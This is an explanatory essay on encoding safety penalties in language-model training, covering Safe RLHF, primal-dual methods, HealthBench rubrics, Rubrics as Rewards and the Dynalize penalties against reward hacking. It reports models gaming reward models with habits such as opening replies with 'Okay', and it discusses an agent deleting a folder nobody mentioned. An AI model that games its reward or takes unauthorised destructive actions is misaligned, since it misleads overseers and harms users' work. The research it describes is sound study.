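Limiting the average harm score is riskier than limiting the average number of stains a robot leaves. Unlike stain counts, harm scores can be negative, so very safe replies can offset harmful ones. If every reply had a harm score of −3, labellers would call about 5% of them unsafe. If half scored −10 and half scored 4, the average would still be −3, but labellers would call about 49% unsafe.

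Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small language model, for three rounds. Crowdworkers labelled 53% of its replies to the test prompts harmful before training and 2.45% afterwards, and they also found the final model more helpful. Each round used newly collected answers, and from the second round the researchers wrote attack prompts to expose remaining weaknesses, so the improvement wasn't due to the multiplier alone.

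The comparison with fixed weights better isolates the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained models on the reward minus ν times the cost, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's replies with those of the original model. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but still did worse than the adjusted multiplier.

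A fixed weight between the seven values might still have worked. The adjustment may have helped mainly during training, because λ falls once the model is safe enough, which leaves more room to improve helpfulness. In either case, the developers, rather than the crowdworkers, still had to choose the limits of 0 and −3.

Several later methods keep the two scores but combine them differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that *Safe RLHF* offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and seeks one that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same multiplier update for models that also process images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and makes the trade-off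 as the model writes its reply.

### Comparisons for the policy, verdicts for the limit

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) uses neither a reward model nor a cost model. In every round of training, evaluators compare pairs of runs for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also judge whether single runs are harmless. The method updates the policy from the comparisons and the multiplier from the single-run judgments.

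The method converts these answers into numbers by assuming a known relation between the difference in quality and the share of evaluators who notice it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 73% of evaluators find run A more helpful than run B, the difference is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 point. Likewise, if 73% call a single run harmless, that run is about 1 point on the safe side of the limit, and the multiplier falls.

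Nobody has to state the limit as a number, because it is the point at which half the evaluators would call a run harmless. Some errors in the assumed relation also do no damage. If every true difference is twice the estimate, the best policy within the limit stays the same, and the multiplier adapts to the new scale. But when all the evaluators agree, the formula gives an infinite difference, which the method has to cap. A run that is slightly but obviously worse then gets the same estimated difference as a disastrous one, the problem Whitfill and Slocum raised about choice frequencies.

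Liu and colleagues prove that the average loss of reward and the average violation of the limit both shrink at least as fast as

1/√T + L · √(log M / M) + γᴴ/(1 − γ),

ignoring a constant factor. T is the number of rounds, M the number of evaluators per question, H the length of a run and γ the discount factor. L measures how strongly an error in the share of evaluators affects the estimated difference. Going from 16 evaluators to 256 reduces the middle term by about 65%. With γ = 0.9 and runs of 80 steps, the last term is only about 0.002.

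The number of answers required is a serious obstacle. The first of the two algorithms needs comparisons for every state-action pair in every round. Even in a test problem with 10 states and 4 actions, 64 evaluators had to make at least 5,120 comparisons per round. The second algorithm compares runs of the current policy with runs of a slightly altered one, so it needs only 128 comparisons and 64 verdicts. However, it learns more slowly. Halving the part of the error that depends on the number of rounds takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times as many for the first algorithm.

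In the test, a program gave all the answers, following exactly the relation that the method assumes. For the first algorithm, most of the benefit of adding evaluators came from going from 16 to 64, and the number of evaluators hardly affected how well the algorithm kept to the limit. Liu and colleagues did not train a language model and leave that for future work.

### Points written by physicians

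A rubric is a checklist in which each item has a point value. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to test language models on 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation, with values from −10 to 10, excluding zero. Another language model marks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the sum of their points divided by the total positive points available.

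Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example while testing their own company's medical assistant. A clinician's patient has haemophilia and is bleeding into a joint, and the patient's blood pressure is dropping. The rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Did the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No |
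| Fails to tell the user to call for emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No |

The reply gets −3 out of a possible 25 points. The first two criteria work like a severity label with three levels, worth 10 points for an early call, 0 for a late one and −10 for none. The point values also imply how much calling for help matters relative to treatment. A reply that contains both treatments but never mentions calling for help gets 5 points, compared with 10 for a reply that only tells the user to call at once. A physician can easily check whether the second reply should rank higher.

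The effect of a point varies between conversations, because the score divides points by the positive total. A 10-point mistake lowers the score by 0.4 in this example, but only by 0.1 in a conversation with 100 positive points. The scale also stops at −10, so if one mistake loses 1 point, a mistake a hundred times worse can't receive a proportionate penalty.

Ravichandran and colleagues set any negative score for a single reply to zero, so once a reply's score has fallen to zero, another dangerous mistake doesn't lower it. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official procedure differently, with negative scores for single conversations counting in the average and only the final average limited to the range from 0 to 1.

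A badly chosen point value matters more in training than in a test. It makes a test result less informative, but if developers use the same score as a reward, the model learns to exploit whatever the points get wrong. *Health-SCORE* (2026) separates the two uses by training models with its own, cheaper rubrics and testing them with the physicians' rubrics. It also reports a check of GPT-4.1, the model that judges HealthBench replies, on 60,896 examples. In five of seven subject areas, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did. This supports GPT-4.1's verdicts on whether a reply meets a criterion, but the check did not test whether −10 is the right number of points.

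### Explicit weights and an overall score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model using a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Other language models wrote these checklists, using reference answers as a guide, and labelled each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid.

Gunjal and colleagues turned the checklists into rewards in two ways. In the explicit version, a judge model checks each item separately, and the reward is the weighted share of items the reply satisfies. They set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In the implicit version, the judge receives the whole checklist with its labels and gives the reply a single score from 1 to 10.

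In the explicit version, a reply earns 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall instead of losing 0.9 for falling into it. The two schemes are equivalent for replies to the same question, since their scores differ by a constant. The weights still have odd consequences. Suppose a checklist has an essential item worth 1.0, an important item worth 0.7 and the pitfall "avoids misinformation", worth 0.9. A reply that meets the first two but contains misinformation gets 1.7 out of 2.6. A reply that meets the important item and avoids misinformation but misses the essential item gets 1.6, so training favors the reply with misinformation.

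The implicit version gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as potentially brittle and hard to tune, but note that explicit weights are easier to interpret. With an overall score, the weighting happens inside the judge model, where nobody can inspect or correct it directly.

In a further test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the weights seemed to matter little. The model scored 37.2% with the full checklists, 38.8% without the importance labels and 37.2% without the pitfalls. Using only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls did not help because language models have difficulty predicting which serious mistakes another model will make.

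One sample checklist supports this explanation. It grades answers to a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The checklist gives 5 points for applying the formula and takes off only 1 for not mentioning that danger. The pitfall is therefore worth 20% as much as the essential item, compared with 90% under the hand-set weights.

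Rubrics written by physicians did no better in training (34.8%) than those written by a model with a reference answer (35.9%). Both comparisons use HealthBench's overall score, which mixes helpfulness and harm, so they don't show that penalties for dangerous mistakes are unnecessary. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes how penalties do seem to help in mathematics. A rubric can penalise faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, which would be rewarded if only the answer were checked.

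### Penalties added during training

If developers can't predict the mistakes, they can wait for them to appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., October 2026) presents a method called Dynalize that takes this approach. Dynalize deals with reward hacking rather than side effects, but in both cases designers can't list every fault beforehand.

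Every five training steps, a language model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent replies and looks for bad habits in those that the reward model scores highly. It can propose a new penalty if it finds the habit in replies to at least two different prompts. A second check discards proposals that overlap with existing penalties. A smaller model then checks every new reply against the active list, and the reward becomes

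(reward-model score) − 0.5 × (number of penalties the reply triggers).

A language model identifies the faults to penalise. The researchers gave every fault the same penalty weight of 0.5, and no person rated how bad each one was.

The reward models learned from people's choices between pairs of replies, so if their scores are accurate, people would choose a reply that scores 0.5 higher about 62% of the time. The 0.5 penalty for any fault is therefore equivalent to a modest difference in quality. A habit that raises the reward model's score by more than 0.5 still increases the total reward after the penalty, which may be why some common habits became rarer but never disappeared.

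Baldo and colleagues tested the method on counselling replies and short stories. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story came to contain the word "galactic". The table compares the models after 200 steps on outside tests judged by a language model.

| Training | Counselling, 1 to 6 | Stories, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
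| Reward model only | 3.37 | 54.8 |
| With added penalties | 3.80 | 60.5 |

The model that proposed the penalties also judged these tests, but two other judges confirmed the advantage in counselling. The researchers also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs of replies that showed the known faults to its training data. The next model trained with it exploited mostly different faults.

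Baldo and colleagues point out that starting a single reply with "Okay" does no harm. The problem is doing it all the time, so a fixed penalty per reply only roughly approximates the harm. The training method also compares each reply with 15 others to the same prompt and rewards it for scoring above their average. If all 16 begin with "Okay", they all lose 0.5 and the comparison stays the same. The penalty works only while some replies still avoid the habit, so catching the habit early is important.

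Penalties also disappear from the list once no sampled reply triggers them, so the fault goes unpenalized if it recurs. In the story test, a penalty for excessive length entered the list at step 25 and had to be added again at step 45.

Some of the proposed faults are debatable. One counselling penalty is for phrases such as "tell me if this misses the mark" before an observation, while HealthBench rewards a model for expressing uncertainty when appropriate. Experts may not be able to settle such cases. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jafari Meimandi and others in which psychiatrists agreed poorly about language models' replies even when they used the same rubric.

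### Agents that can delete files

A software agent that deletes a folder nobody mentioned resembles the robot on the rug much more than a chatbot that gives a harmful answer does. The user wanted something else, and the agent could usually have done it without touching the folder.

The training experiments described above don't provide a penalty for unauthorised changes of this kind. Dai and colleagues trained a model to answer single questions, Baldo and colleagues' models wrote counselling replies and stories, and Gunjal and colleagues list tool use as future work.

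Their methods would need changes before they suited such an agent. A safe-or-unsafe label could become a label for authorised and unauthorised changes, but it would treat the loss of a temporary file like the loss of the only copy of a thesis. A uniform penalty of 0.5 would do the same. A limit on average cost would let many very careful runs offset the loss of the thesis.

It is in one respect easier to assign a penalty to a deleted file than to a harmful reply, because the user can estimate how long the file would take to replace. That may be five minutes with a backup or weeks of rewriting without one. The user's time then serves as the common unit for penalties, provided that the agent can find out whether there is a backup before it deletes anything.
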